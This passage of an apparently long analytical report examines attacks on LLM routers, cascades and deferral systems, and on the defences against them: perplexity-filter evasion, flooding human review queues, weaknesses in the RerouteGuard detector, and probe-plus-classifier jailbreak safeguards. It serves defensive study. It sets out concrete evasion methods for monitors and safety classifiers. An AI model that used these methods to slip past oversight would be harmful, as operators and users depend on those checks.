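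The untargeted attack cut the system's accuracy to 17.2 percent. Attacks targeting the first and second experts left accuracy at 54.4 and 45.4 percent respectively. These figures almost exactly match those experts' own accuracies, so nearly every image must have gone to the targeted expert. The attack targeting the weakest expert left accuracy at 13.4 percent. If the images it redirected were typical of the whole set, it redirected about 89 percent of the set.

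### Training a rejector to resist

The proposed defense, called SARD, adds a penalty to the training loss. For each handler j, the loss becomes

*Φ(r/ρ, x, j) + ν · (largest change in the score gaps between j and the other handlers)*

where the largest change is over all inputs within the allowed distance of x, and ρ and ν are settings that the developer chooses. If expert A leads expert B by 0.5 and a small change to the image can shift that gap by 0.8, an attacker can reverse their order. The penalty pushes the possible shift down, and the first term rewards a clear lead for the right handler.

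The researchers also tested the method on California house prices and on object detection in photographs. The table compares ordinary and SARD rejectors with the main model working alone on unmodified inputs. Higher is better except for house prices, where the measure is the typical size of the error.

| Task | Main model alone | Rejector | No attack | Untargeted attack | Worst targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
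| Image categories | 61.0 | Ordinary | 72.8 | 17.2 | 13.4 |
| | | SARD | 67.0 | 49.8 | 62.1 |
| House prices | 0.27 | Ordinary | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| | | SARD | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Object detection | 39.5 | Ordinary | 44.4 | 9.7 | 17.4 |
| | | SARD | 43.9 | 39.0 | 39.5 |

SARD greatly reduces the damage on all three tasks. Montreuil and colleagues compare it only with the ordinary rejector, but an operator could also always use the main model, which would leave no rejector to attack. On house prices, SARD under attack still did better than the main model alone. On object detection, it did about the same. On image categories, it did slightly better under targeted attacks but 11 points worse under the untargeted one. Without an attack, it also lost about half the benefit of referral, raising accuracy from 61.0 to 67.0 percent instead of 72.8.

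SARD therefore makes the most sense for an operator who expects occasional attacks and wants to keep some of the benefit of referral the rest of the time. An operator under constant attack might do better without referral on some tasks if the main model can withstand the altered inputs, which these experiments didn't test.

The training also takes much more computation, because the program has to attack its own rejector to find the largest change for each handler. With four handlers and 40 attack steps, each pass through the data takes 1 + 4 × 40 = 161 times as much computation as ordinary training. The image rejector also needed 1,500 passes instead of 500, so its training took 483 times as much computation in total. Montreuil and colleagues call the added computation modest on current hardware, which may be true for the very small network they used. For a rejector built on a language model,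 it could make training impractical.

### What the guarantee covers

The method comes with a mathematical guarantee called consistency. In its simplest form, with the logistic version of the loss, it states that

*excess worst-case cost ≤ ε₀ + 0.69 · ε₁*

The excess is the gap between this system's cost under the worst allowed attack and the lowest cost any system of this kind could achieve. ε₀ measures how far the main model is from the best possible one, and ε₁ measures how far the rejector's training loss is from its minimum. If ε₀ is 0.02 and ε₁ is 0.05, the excess is at most about 0.055. A developer who trains the rejector well on the substitute loss therefore also reduces the system's cost under attack.

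This guarantee doesn't ensure a low loss, because even the best possible rejector may do badly under attack. It also doesn't ensure that a particular case will go to the right expert. Finally, it assumes that training finds the worst input within the allowed distance, but the program only searches for it approximately.

The guarantee also covers only input changes within a set distance. In the image tests, the attacker could change each pixel by at most 8 steps out of 255. Adding ten tokens to the front of a question is not a small change of this kind. The three tests used images and housing data, so they don't show how well the method would protect a system that refers written questions to an expert.

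In *Adversarial Robustness in One-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, Montreuil, Yu and colleagues extend the approach to systems whose main model and rejector are trained together, and report better robustness for these systems too.

### Flooding the reviewers

Montreuil and colleagues mention that an attacker could overload an expert, but their experiments don't measure this. A simulated expert's accuracy doesn't fall as it receives more cases, while human reviewers have a limited number of hours.

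Suppose a team can review 200 cases a day and a confidence trigger normally refers exactly 200, all of them worth checking. An attacker then submits 2,000 harmless cases a day that are written to look uncertain. If reviewers take cases from the queue at random, the number of genuine cases they review on the first day is

*C · G / (G + A)*

where C is the team's capacity, G the number of genuine referrals and A the number of needless ones. This gives 200 × 200 / 2,200, or about 18. The other 182 genuine cases wait, and the team spends 91 percent of its time on the attacker's cases.

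The damage can outlast the attack. After one day, 2,000 cases remain in the queue, and a team with no spare capacity never catches up unless it discards some. If the trigger normally referred only 180 cases a day, the team would have 20 spare reviews a day and could clear the backlog in 99 days.

An obvious response is to lower the confidence threshold so that the trigger refers fewer cases. The next table shows what could happen, using invented counts of the cases below each threshold.

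| Threshold | Genuine referrals | Needless referrals | Genuine cases reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 200 | 2,000 | 18 |
| 0.60 | 90 | 2,000 | 9 |
| 0.50 | 40 | 1,900 | 4 |
| 0.40 | 10 | 1,000 | 2 |
| 0.30 | 0 | 200 | 0 |

At a threshold of 0.30, the queue is back to 200 cases and the team appears to be keeping up, but every case it reviews comes from the attacker. Lowering the threshold removes the most confident cases first. The attacker has pushed the needless cases to very low confidence, so the genuine cases drop out before the needless ones. Reviewing the least confident cases first would fail for the same reason.

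A lower threshold does help if the attacker can't lower confidence very far. If all 2,000 cases scored between 0.70 and 0.80, a threshold of 0.70 would exclude them, along with any genuine cases in that range. The attacks that Obadinma and Zhu tested typically lowered stated confidence by less than 20 points. But an attacker who only wants to waste reviewers' time can submit truly ambiguous questions, which will correctly receive low confidence scores, instead of disguising easy ones.

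Limiting referrals per account would work better. If each account could cause at most two referrals a day, the attacker would need 1,000 accounts to submit 2,000 needless cases in a day. The limit would also block the third referral for an honest customer with three difficult cases in one day, so the operator would need a way to make exceptions.

The operator also has to decide what happens to cases that nobody has time to review. If the system releases its answer anyway, an attacker can flood the queue and then submit the bad case they care about, which has a 9 percent chance of review that day instead of a near certainty. If the system holds the answer until someone reviews it, the bad case doesn't get through, but most honest customers with doubtful cases have to wait too.

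## Filters that try to detect rerouting inputs

An operator can put a filter in front of a router to catch queries that contain a trigger, but the filter has to cost much less than the strong model. At 2024 prices, splitting queries evenly between GPT-4 and Mixtral costs $12.47 per million tokens, compared with $24.70 for GPT-4 alone. If GPT-4 also checked every query at the same price per token, the total would be $37.17, which is more than using GPT-4 with no router or filter. Shafran and colleagues make low cost the first requirement for any defense, which rules out several that might otherwise work.

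### Perplexity filtering and how to evade it

The filter that needs the least compute uses perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. The operator computes the perplexity of each query in a trusted set, picks a threshold above most of those values, and flags any new query whose perplexity exceeds it.

Shafran and colleagues tested such a filter on school mathematics problems, with one randomly chosen gadget per router. On the similarity-weighted router, a threshold of 55 caught 97 percent of the attacked queries and flagged 3 percent of the normal ones. They then gave the attacker a simple countermeasure. The random token search normally keeps the candidate gadget c′ with the highest router score. The new version keeps the one with the highest value of

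*S(c′‖x) − α · |PPL(c′) − ρ|*

PPL(c′) is the gadget's perplexity, ρ is the average perplexity of 100 ordinary mathematics problems, and α is 0.01. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ρ is 40. A candidate with a score of 0.80 and a perplexity of 140 gets 0.80 − 1.00 = −0.20, while one with a score of 0.65 and a perplexity of 50 gets 0.65 − 0.10 = 0.55, so the search keeps the more natural one. The attacker aims for normal perplexity rather than the lowest possible because text that is much more predictable than ordinary queries can also look suspicious.

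The threshold of 55 caught none of the queries attacked with the new gadget, but that result covers only one gadget. Across ten gadgets per router, an attacked mathematics problem had a higher perplexity than a normal one 66 to 71 percent of the time, where 50 percent would be no better than chance. For multiple-choice questions and open-ended requests, the figure was 50 to 55 percent.

The evasion made the attack less effective. The table shows upgrade rates in percent for the original gadgets and for those with normal perplexity.

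| Router | Open-ended | Multiple choice | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity-weighted ranking | 100 → 100 | 90 → 59 | 98 → 70 |
| Matrix factorization | 100 → 98 | 78 → 74 | 100 → 98 |
| BERT | 100 → 98 | 100 → 66 | 100 → 88 |
| Fine-tuned Llama | 73 → 51 | 95 → 89 | 94 → 81 |

The average fell from 94 to 81 percent. Shafran and colleagues write that the evasion has no significant effect on the attack's success, which is true of the matrix factorization router but not of the others. On multiple-choice questions, the similarity-weighted router's 59 percent is not far above the 49 percent reached with ten random tokens and no search.

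An attacker could probably recover some of this loss by choosing α separately for each router. At α = 0.01, a difference of 10 in perplexity counts as much as a difference of 0.1 in the router's score. That penalty is small on the matrix factorization router, where gadgets raise the score a lot, but very large on the similarity-weighted router, where Zhang and colleagues measured an average rise of only 0.016. On that router, the search must have mostly optimized perplexity. The average losses fit this explanation, since they were smaller on routers where gadgets raised the score more: 3 points on the matrix factorization router, 14 on the Llama router, 16 on BERT and 20 on the similarity-weighted router. Shafran and colleagues also expect that a better α would help the attacker.

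### Readable triggers and varied traffic

An attacker who uses readable triggers doesn't need to optimize perplexity at all. Zhang and colleagues measured the average perplexity of normal and attacked queries:

| | Multiple choice | Mathematics | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal queries | 26.5 | 38.6 | 49.2 |
| With a readable trigger from GPT-4o | 32.5 | 44.4 | 51.7 |
| With a gadget from random token search | 74.4 | 113.0 | 330.8 |
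| With a trigger from gradient search | 64.4 | 107.2 | 334.0 |

Normal queries also vary widely in perplexity. A threshold of 55 suits mathematics problems but would probably flag many open-ended requests, which average 49.2. The researchers avoided this by setting their threshold at 223.59, the highest perplexity of any normal query in the data they used to choose it. At that threshold, the filter caught none of the attacked multiple-choice questions and very few of the attacked mathematics problems.

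The filter did better on ordinary users' questions, catching nearly two-thirds of the gadgets from random token search, but it also raised many false alarms. Half of the questions in that test set were normal and half were attacked. With readable triggers, the filter caught no attacks and was right 43 percent of the time, so it must have flagged about 14 percent of the normal questions. A chatbot that accepts any kind of text has no single normal level of perplexity.

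Sun and colleagues found the same tradeoff when they tried to protect a two-model cascade that predicts gold prices from headlines. They tested three filters that delete a suspicious ending from a query. The first checks for high perplexity, the second for handwritten patterns, and the third for an unusual number of characters per token, because gibberish tends to break into short tokens. The table gives results in percent for each filter at its weakest and strongest settings. The ranges cover different versions of the attack.

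| Filter | Setting | Attacks stopped | Normal inputs harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Weakest | 14–17 | 6.6 |
| | Strongest | 59–62.5 | 24.8 |
| Handwritten patterns | Weakest | 3.5–16 | 2.0 |
| | Strongest | 22–26.5 | 6.5 |
| Characters per token | Weakest | 30.5–33.5 | 14.7 |
| | Strongest | 76.5–81 | 45.5 |

The paper doesn't describe adapting the suffixes to these filters, and an attacker who did so would probably do better. The team also tried adding random noise to the suffix's embeddings. Under the version of the attack that reduced accuracy the most, the noise raised accuracy from 23 to 29 percent, compared with 78 percent without an attack. The team added noise only to the suffix, which a real operator would first have to find.

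### Checking or rewriting the query with another model

A language model could judge whether a query looks natural, or paraphrase every query, which would probably remove any gibberish. Shafran and colleagues consider both methods impractical because each adds a model call to every query.

This objection assumes a high-quality model, but at 2024 prices, a call to Mixtral would use up only about 2 percent of the savings from routing. The other objections are more serious. Attackers can optimize text to look natural to a language model as well as to have low perplexity. Paraphrasing can also make the answers worse, because models are sensitive to wording. An operator could avoid that by giving the paraphrase only to the router and sending the original query to the chosen model. But a readable trigger is an ordinary English request, so it would probably survive paraphrasing. Cheaper changes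 to the text don't work well either, as Tang and colleagues found when they inserted spaces into their suffixes.

Zhang and colleagues tested two small guard models from Meta that developers already use, though neither was built to recognize rerouting. Prompt Guard, which has 86 million parameters and detects prompt injections and jailbreaks, flagged at least 87 percent of the attacked queries but also nearly all the normal ones. Llama Guard, which has 1 billion parameters and detects unsafe content, flagged about half of the attacked queries and half of the normal ones. A widely used safety model is unlikely to flag half of all school mathematics problems as unsafe, so the researchers may have set it up incorrectly.

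They also had the four RouteLLM routers vote on each query. The attacks still succeeded at least 99 percent of the time, more often than they had against some of the routers alone. Triggers transfer easily within this family, so a vote among routers with different designs might work better, but the operator would have to run several routers for every query.

### Limits for each user

An operator can also look for users whose queries go to the strong model unusually often. Shafran and colleagues suggest giving each user a separate threshold that adjusts over time, so that roughly the same share of every user's queries goes to the strong model.

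A router that sets each user's threshold from that user's own scores doesn't have to recognize a trigger. If a user adds a trigger to every query, the threshold rises along with the scores, and the bill stays about the same. A user who adds it only to the most important queries could choose which ones go to the strong model, but couldn't increase the total number sent there.

The same limit would also affect honest users with hard questions. If a router treats all coding questions as hard, as the BERT-based one in *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* does, a programmer would look the same as an attacker.

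The limit also requires some query history, which an attacker can avoid building up by opening new accounts. Suppose half of all queries normally go to the strong model, and the operator acts when a user's first ten queries all go there. This would happen by chance to about 1 in 1,000 users with typical questions. An attacker who changes accounts after nine queries would never reach the limit. If each query saves them 2 cents, as in the earlier example of a cheap application, each account saves them 18 cents. Requiring a phone number or payment card could make new accounts cost more than that, but an attacker who only wants to run up the operator's bill may be willing to pay.

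Limits on the use of the strong model don't help against an attacker who wants queries routed to the weak model. They also fail when an attacker adds triggers to other people's queries, because the limits then apply to the victims.

### How RerouteGuard works

RerouteGuard, the detector that Zhang and colleagues built, learns to recognize attacked queries from examples. It compares each new query with queries that are known to be normal. The developers prepared it as follows:

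1. They scored 38,547 real questions with the four RouteLLM routers and kept the 11,557 that were in the lower half on all four. They chose easy questions because attackers who want to raise costs target those.
2. They made 50 triggers with each of three attack methods: random token search, gradient search and readable text from GPT-4o. They used 30 of each for training, 10 for validation and 10 for testing.
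3. They put a randomly chosen trigger in front of each question to make an attacked version.
4. They formed pairs of queries. A pair got the label 0 if both queries were normal or both were attacked, and 1 if there was one of each. In about half of the mixed pairs, the attacked query was the normal one with a trigger added, so only the trigger could tell them apart.

They then trained a siamese network, which processes both queries in a pair with the same encoder. The encoder, a small multilingual language model called XLM-RoBERTa, turns the queries into embeddings u and v. A classifier C then computes the probability that the pair is mixed:

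*p = C(u, v, |u − v|, u ⊙ v)*

Here |u − v| holds the differences between the two embeddings, number by number, and u ⊙ v holds the products. Training minimizes 0.65 times the classifier's ordinary error (cross-entropy) plus 0.35 times a contrastive loss, which moves embeddings of the same kind together. In simplified form, for a query with embedding u and another query v of the same kind, the contrastive loss is

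*−ln( exp(u·v / T) / Σ exp(u·w / T) )*

where w runs over the queries in the comparison, including v, and T is a setting. Suppose T is 0.5 and there are only two other queries, one of each kind. If u has a similarity of 0.9 to the query of its own kind and 0.2 to the other, the loss is 0.22. If the similarities are the other way round, it is 1.62.

RerouteGuard pairs each new query with four normal questions from the training data and blocks the query if the network classifies at least three of the four pairs as mixed. If each comparison had an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly classifying a pair as mixed, the vote would reduce the false-alarm rate to 0.37 percent. But all four comparisons include the same new query, so they aren't independent and the real benefit is smaller.

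The check takes 0.009 seconds, compared with 0.04 seconds for the fastest of the four routers, so RerouteGuard easily meets the cost requirement.

### Accuracy and false alarms

The researchers tested the detector on equal numbers of normal and attacked queries. They don't report false-alarm rates for each type of question, but the accuracy figures limit how high those rates could have been.

| Type of question | Normal queries | Accuracy | Highest false-alarm rate this allows |
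|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users' questions | 3,856 | 100% | About 1% |
| Multiple choice | 100 | 100% | About 1% |
| Mathematics | 100 | 99–100% | About 3% |
| Open-ended requests | 72 | 100% | 0% |

These are the rates in the test, and three of the samples are small. A detector with a true false-alarm rate of 4 percent would raise none in 72 queries about 5 percent of the time. (The 3,856 ordinary questions are also puzzling, because a tenth of the easy questions, the share set aside for testing, would be only about 1,156.)

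The paper gives an average false-alarm rate below 2.5 percent in its introduction and below 4 percent in its conclusion. Both can be true because they are upper limits. The higher one may reflect a separate test on 11,421 difficult questions, where the detector was right 96 percent of the time and so wrongly flagged about 4 percent, or some 460 questions. Zhang and colleagues say this has almost no effect on normal use, but the detector makes the most mistakes on difficult questions, for which customers most need the strong model.

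Comparing queries in pairs helped. An ordinary classifier trained to judge one query at a time did well on open-ended questions like those in its training data, but flagged more than 85 percent of the normal multiple-choice and mathematics questions. It had apparently learned to treat anything unfamiliar as an attack. RerouteGuard avoided this problem on both of these question types, the only unfamiliar ones in the test. The paper gives no separate results for program code, long documents or other languages, so an operator would want to check for the same problem there.

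### Attacks the detector had not trained on

The triggers in the test were new, but they came from the same three methods as the training triggers. No experiment left one method out of training to see whether the detector would still catch it. Near-perfect accuracy therefore shows that RerouteGuard recognizes new examples of known attacks, but not how it would handle a new kind of attack.

Neither paper tests RerouteGuard against R2A, which Tang and colleagues posted about eleven weeks after the RerouteGuard paper. R2A adds its text after the query, whereas all the triggers in RerouteGuard's training came before it. The detector's encoder also processes at most 256 tokens, so a suffix on a long query could go unchecked unless the operator checks the query in several pieces.

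The paper's results on blocking attacks also cover only attempts to push queries to the strong model. The paper doesn't report whether RerouteGuard stops the triggers that sent harmful prompts to Mixtral, although the researchers had measured that danger.

They did test two adaptive attacks, in which the attacker optimizes against the detector as well as the router. In the gray-box version, the random token search subtracts half of the detector's attack probability from the router's score, and none of the attacks succeeded. In the white-box version, the attacker uses the gradients of both models, and 26 to 32 percent of attacks succeeded, depending on the router.

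An attacker could probably beat both results. The gray-box search applies the detector to the trigger alone, while the detector will later judge the trigger and query together. If nearly every string of random tokens gets an attack probability close to 1, the penalty is also about the same for every candidate and gives the search no direction. The white-box formula seems to contain a mistake. As printed, it adds the term

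*−ln(attack probability)*

to the loss. Minimizing that term makes a trigger easier to detect. It may only be a misprint, but if the experiment used the printed formula, the attacker was partly working against themselves.

The white-box figures are also averages over several triggers. If 30 percent means that three triggers in ten almost always evade the detector, an attacker would use one of those and succeed close to 100 percent of the time. The researchers left readable triggers out of the adaptive tests because the method for generating them uses no feedback. But an attacker with access to the detector could have GPT-4o write a hundred openings and keep any that pass.

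### Training the router itself

Developers can also use adversarial training, adding attacked queries with the correct labels to the router's training data. Unlike in the backdoor of Lin and colleagues, the copies with a trigger would keep the original label, so that the router learns to ignore the added text.

A short literature search found no published test of this defense on a router for text queries. The closest work is SARD, the training method for systems that refer cases to experts, which its developers did not test on text. A developer would need to keep generating new gadgets during training, because each search for gadgets finds a different one. This is feasible for the BERT router, but the similarity-weighted router cannot be trained this way because it has no trained parameters.

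Sun and colleagues advise developers of cascades to avoid very lightweight decision components, watch for unusual patterns of escalation, and test the system under attack. The first recommendation conflicts with the need for those components to use little compute.

### When attacks are rare

Even an excellent detector can block far more legitimate queries than attacks when attacks are rare. Suppose a service receives a million queries, of which 0.1 percent are attacks, and its filter catches every attack but has a false-alarm rate of 2.5 percent. The filter blocks all 1,000 attacks and about 25,000 legitimate queries, so fewer than 4 in 100 blocked queries are attacks. The next table shows how this share changes with other rates.

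| Attacks per million queries | False-alarm rate | Normal queries blocked | Share of blocked queries that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4% | 39,960 | 2.4% |
| 1,000 | 2.5% | 24,975 | 3.8% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 9,990 | 9.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 999 | 50% |
| 200,000 | 2.5% | 20,000 | 91% |

The accuracy figures in the RerouteGuard paper hide this problem because half of the test queries were attacks.

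Such a filter would rarely be worth using against attacks that only raise costs. If each query and its answer total 1,000 tokens, moving 1,000 queries from Mixtral to GPT-4 costs at most $24.46 at 2024 prices. The operator would refuse 25,000 legitimate queries to save less than $25. The filter is much more worthwhile during a flood of attacks, as in the last row, so an operator could leave it off until the strong model's share of queries rises sharply. A sharp rise can have a cause other than an attack, but then the filter would refuse only some legitimate queries until someone investigates.

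Shafran and colleagues suggest sending flagged queries to the weak model instead of refusing them. This defeats a cost attack and still gives honest users an answer, though sometimes a worse one. But an attacker who wants the weak model to answer a harmful request can then add enough gibberish to set off the filter, without searching for a trigger that lowers the router's score. Sending flagged queries to the strong model would prevent that, but any cost attack that set off the filter would then succeed. If the weak model is poorly guarded and the operator also needs to limit costs, the remaining option is to refuse flagged queries, including the 25,000 honest ones.

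## Safeguards that escalate suspicious requests

Developers built the routers in the earlier experiments to save money and did not train them to withstand attacks. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses a similar design for a safeguard that it expects people to attack. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest version, which is meant to stop users from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A check that uses very little compute screens every exchange between a user and Claude, and a stronger classifier examines only the suspicious ones.

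### The probe and the classifier

The lightweight check is a linear probe, which multiplies each of Claude's activations by a learned weight and sums the results into a score for how harmful the exchange looks. Claude computes these activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no work. For a probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

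A single odd token could set off a probe that judged tokens individually, so the developers average the score over 16 tokens during training. If 15 tokens score −4 and one scores 8 (invented numbers), the average is −3.25, still well on the harmless side. When the probe is in use, a running average likewise limits the effect of any one token.

If the averaged score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. This classifier judges the answer together with the prompt. The system then combines the two scores:

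*final score = 0.55 · probe score + 0.45 · classifier score*

Suppose the system refuses when the final score is above 0. If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −4, the final score is −0.7 and the user gets the answer. If the classifier gives 3 instead, the final score is 2.45 and the system refuses.

Combining the scores helps because the probe and the classifier make different mistakes. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks by human testers, the combination let fewer attacks through than two separate classifiers that use more compute. The researchers chose the weights for this comparison using the same exchanges they tested it on, so the advantage may be slightly smaller on new attacks.

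### Computing costs and refusals

If the first check costs c₁ per exchange, the second costs c₂ and a share e of exchanges reaches the second, the average cost is

*c₁ + e · c₂*

In an earlier version of the cascade, the first check was a separate language model that used about a third as much compute as the second and escalated about 10 percent of traffic. With the second check's compute, c₂, set to 1, the average per request was 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43. The probe uses almost no compute and escalated 5.5 percent of traffic, so the average falls to about 0.055, which matches the eightfold reduction the paper reports.

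The paper's main claim is a 40-fold reduction in compute relative to a single large classifier, which used 50 percent more compute than Anthropic's previous system. Compared with that previous system, the reduction is about 29-fold, and some of it came from a newer classifier model and more efficient software rather than from the cascade. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the classifiers add roughly 1 percent to the compute used for Claude Opus 4, down from 23.7 percent for the original version.

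To measure how often the system would refuse requests, the team ran it in the background on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. For every million exchanges, the probe escalated about 55,000 and the whole system flagged about 500 for refusal. Refusing everything the probe escalated would have produced 110 times as many refusals. Escalating first lets the developers set a low threshold for the probe without annoying many users.

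Anthropic describes the resulting 0.05 percent as the refusal rate on harmless queries, and as an 87 percent drop from the original system's 0.38 percent. The paper's figure includes all refusals, even correct ones, so the rate for harmless queries can only be lower. But the new design does not account for the whole drop. The team's rebuilt version of the older system refused only 0.073 percent of production traffic, and the two intermediate designs refused less than the final one does. Refusals may also affect some users more than others, because the probe flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the separate classifiers did.

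### What human testers found

Anthropic offered rewards to people who could get past the safeguards and obtain detailed answers to eight dangerous questions. The researchers counted a single attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it produced answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

| System | Running cost (older system = 100) | Production traffic refused | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities |
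|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older system | 100 | 0.073% | 695,000 | 13 |
| Single large classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 226,000 | 2 |
| Earlier cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 569,000 | 5 |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 198,000 | 1 |

The final system had the lowest rate of vulnerabilities per attempt, but one vulnerability is too few for a reliable comparison. If its true rate matched the earlier cascade's, testers would find one vulnerability or none in 198,000 attempts about 48 percent of the time. Even at the older system's rate, this would happen about 12 percent of the time. These calculations treat attempts as independent, although testers learn from their failures. The results better support the conclusion that the cascade saves a lot of money without becoming obviously easier to defeat.

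In an estimated 1,736 hours, no tester found a universal jailbreak, meaning a single strategy that got sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions. Testers in the reward program didn't find one for the earlier cascade either, but according to a footnote in the paper, experts outside the program did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The final system may therefore also have a universal jailbreak that the testers missed.

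### The limit set by the first check

However good the classifier is, it can stop only the exchanges that the probe passes on. For harmful exchanges:

*share caught = (share escalated) × (share of escalated exchanges that the system refuses)*

If the probe escalates 90 percent of harmful exchanges to the classifier and the system refuses 99 percent of those, the system catches 89.1 percent overall. A perfect classifier would raise this only to 90 percent. If a new attack reduces the share of harmful exchanges that the probe escalates to 60 percent, the system can't catch more than 60 percent, even with a perfect human reviewer in place of the classifier.

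An operator who sets a threshold to fit a budget ignores this limit. For the earlier cascade, Cunningham and colleagues instead set the first threshold low enough to escalate the vast majority of examples from their internal testing, and accepted having to check about 10 percent of traffic. But those examples came from known attacks, and a new attack might score lower.

Unlike a router, which scores the query once, the probe keeps scoring as Claude writes. An attacker therefore has to keep the score low until the harmful part of the answer is finished. Anthropic also argues that a model's internal activations are much harder to manipulate than its output. That may be true of Claude, but the earlier image experiments changed the scores of confidence probes without changing the model's answers.

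A mistake by the probe can also affect the final decision after escalation, because the final score combines the probe's score with the classifier's. If the probe's score barely passes the threshold, it lowers the final score, so the classifier's score must be higher to trigger a refusal.

### Random audits

An operator can catch some of the probe's misses by also sending the classifier a random sample of low-scoring exchanges. If the operator audits a share q of them, the probability of sampling at least one of a person's n attempts is

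*1 − (1 − q)ⁿ*

With an audit rate of 1 percent and 100 attempts, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 percent.

| Audit rate | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | Nearly 100% |

An attacker can't improve these odds by changing the text, because selection for an audit doesn't depend on the probe's score. Auditing 1 percent of the exchanges that the probe doesn't escalate would raise the classifier's share of traffic from 5.5 to 6.4 percent and the cost of running it by only about a sixth.

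The classifier still has to recognize the attack. If it recognizes 80 percent of the harmful exchanges it examines, the chance of catching at least one of 100 attempts falls from 63 to 55 percent. Because 99 percent of attempts aren't audited, someone who already has a working jailbreak and needs only one answer will probably get it. Audits therefore work mainly against people who need many attempts. Spreading the attempts over many accounts doesn't reduce the chance that an audit finds one, but the attacker loses only one account if the operator closes the one it caught.

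Audits also let the operator estimate how much the probe misses, but they require a lot of traffic. If one in 100,000 low-scoring exchanges is harmful, auditing 1 percent of ten million such exchanges means checking 100,000 to find about one harmful exchange.

### Switching to a safer model

Some developers respond to a suspicious request by switching models instead of refusing. OpenAI announced one such system in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025). When ChatGPT detected signs of acute distress, it would send the conversation to a reasoning model, regardless of which model the user had chosen. OpenAI said that in its tests, reasoning models followed safety guidelines more consistently and were more resistant to adversarial prompts.

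Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement quoted by Willison that the trigger covered "sensitive and emotional topics" when testing began. The router evaluates each message separately, and ChatGPT names the active model if the user asks. The Decoder reports that users identified one of the models the router switches to as a special safety version of GPT-5.

OpenAI sends suspected hacking requests to a less capable model. GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from February 2026, was the first that OpenAI treated as having High capability in cybersecurity, although it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes automated monitors that look for suspicious activity and send high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2. This rerouting could affect a user's whole account, and users could restore their access by verifying their identity. OpenAI planned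 to switch to judging requests individually in most cases.

OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes error messages and temporary loss of access, instead of a switch to another model, for two newer models in its API, GPT-5.6 Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber. If an application doesn't give OpenAI a separate identifier for each user, the whole organization can lose access, so a malicious user could try to shut down the application by sending requests that look like hacking.

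Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers that detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, the development of advanced AI models, and attempts to copy Claude's abilities. It has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable 5 routed flagged requests to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that the later Claude Opus 5.5 also switches models.

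| Product | Trigger | Model that takes over | Tests of the safeguard in these sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Acute distress, later sensitive or emotional topics | A reasoning model or a stricter version of GPT-5 | None |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Suspicious hacking activity | GPT-5.2 | None |
| Claude Fable 5 | High-risk topics, including hacking and biology | Opus 4.8, later Opus 5 for biology | Red-teaming and a reward program |
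| Claude Opus 5.5 | Offensive hacking, dual-use biology, some work on advanced AI models | Opus 4.8 for hacking, Opus 5 for the rest | None |

### How Fable 5's safeguards held up

Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards and found no universal jailbreak, according to The Hacker News (2026). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) concludes that breaking the cybersecurity safeguards is "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

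Three days after the release, the US government imposed export controls on both models because it learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around the safeguards. Anthropic gives its account in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The researchers got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to demonstrate an exploit. Anthropic found that many less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. The government lifted the controls on June 30.

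By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but flags harmless coding requests more often than before. The 99 percent figure covers only that technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier will handle a new one.

Anthropic attributes the limited damage partly to a "safety margin". It sets the classifiers to flag many requests that are probably harmless, so an attack that lowers the score slightly unlocks only those requests. The margin was especially wide for biology, where Fable 5 initially blocked almost everything. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a retrained classifier cut biology-related switches by about 85 percent in the company's tests. At launch, fewer than 5 percent of sessions had a switch of any kind, including correct ones.

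An attacker could also try to trigger a switch in someone else's conversation. The checks on Opus 5 and 5.5 cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text that the user didn't write can cause a switch. The conversation then stays on the less capable model unless the user changes it back. An attacker could therefore try to degrade other people's answers by putting suspicious-looking text on a web page, though none of these sources reports such an attack.

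Anthropic planned to limit Fable 5's help with developing advanced AI models without telling the user. It dropped the secrecy after an outcry (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*). A visible switch is fairer to honest users, but it gives attackers the kind of information that R2A used to train its surrogate router.

To discourage large-scale attempts, Anthropic charges for some refused requests, according to its developer guide *Refusals and fallback*. This applies to biology but not cybersecurity, because the company charges only in categories where false alarms are uncommon. At a hypothetical price of one cent per attempt, 198,000 attempts would cost $1,980, which might deter a hobbyist but not a well-funded group.

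### Detecting attacks is nearly as hard as resisting them

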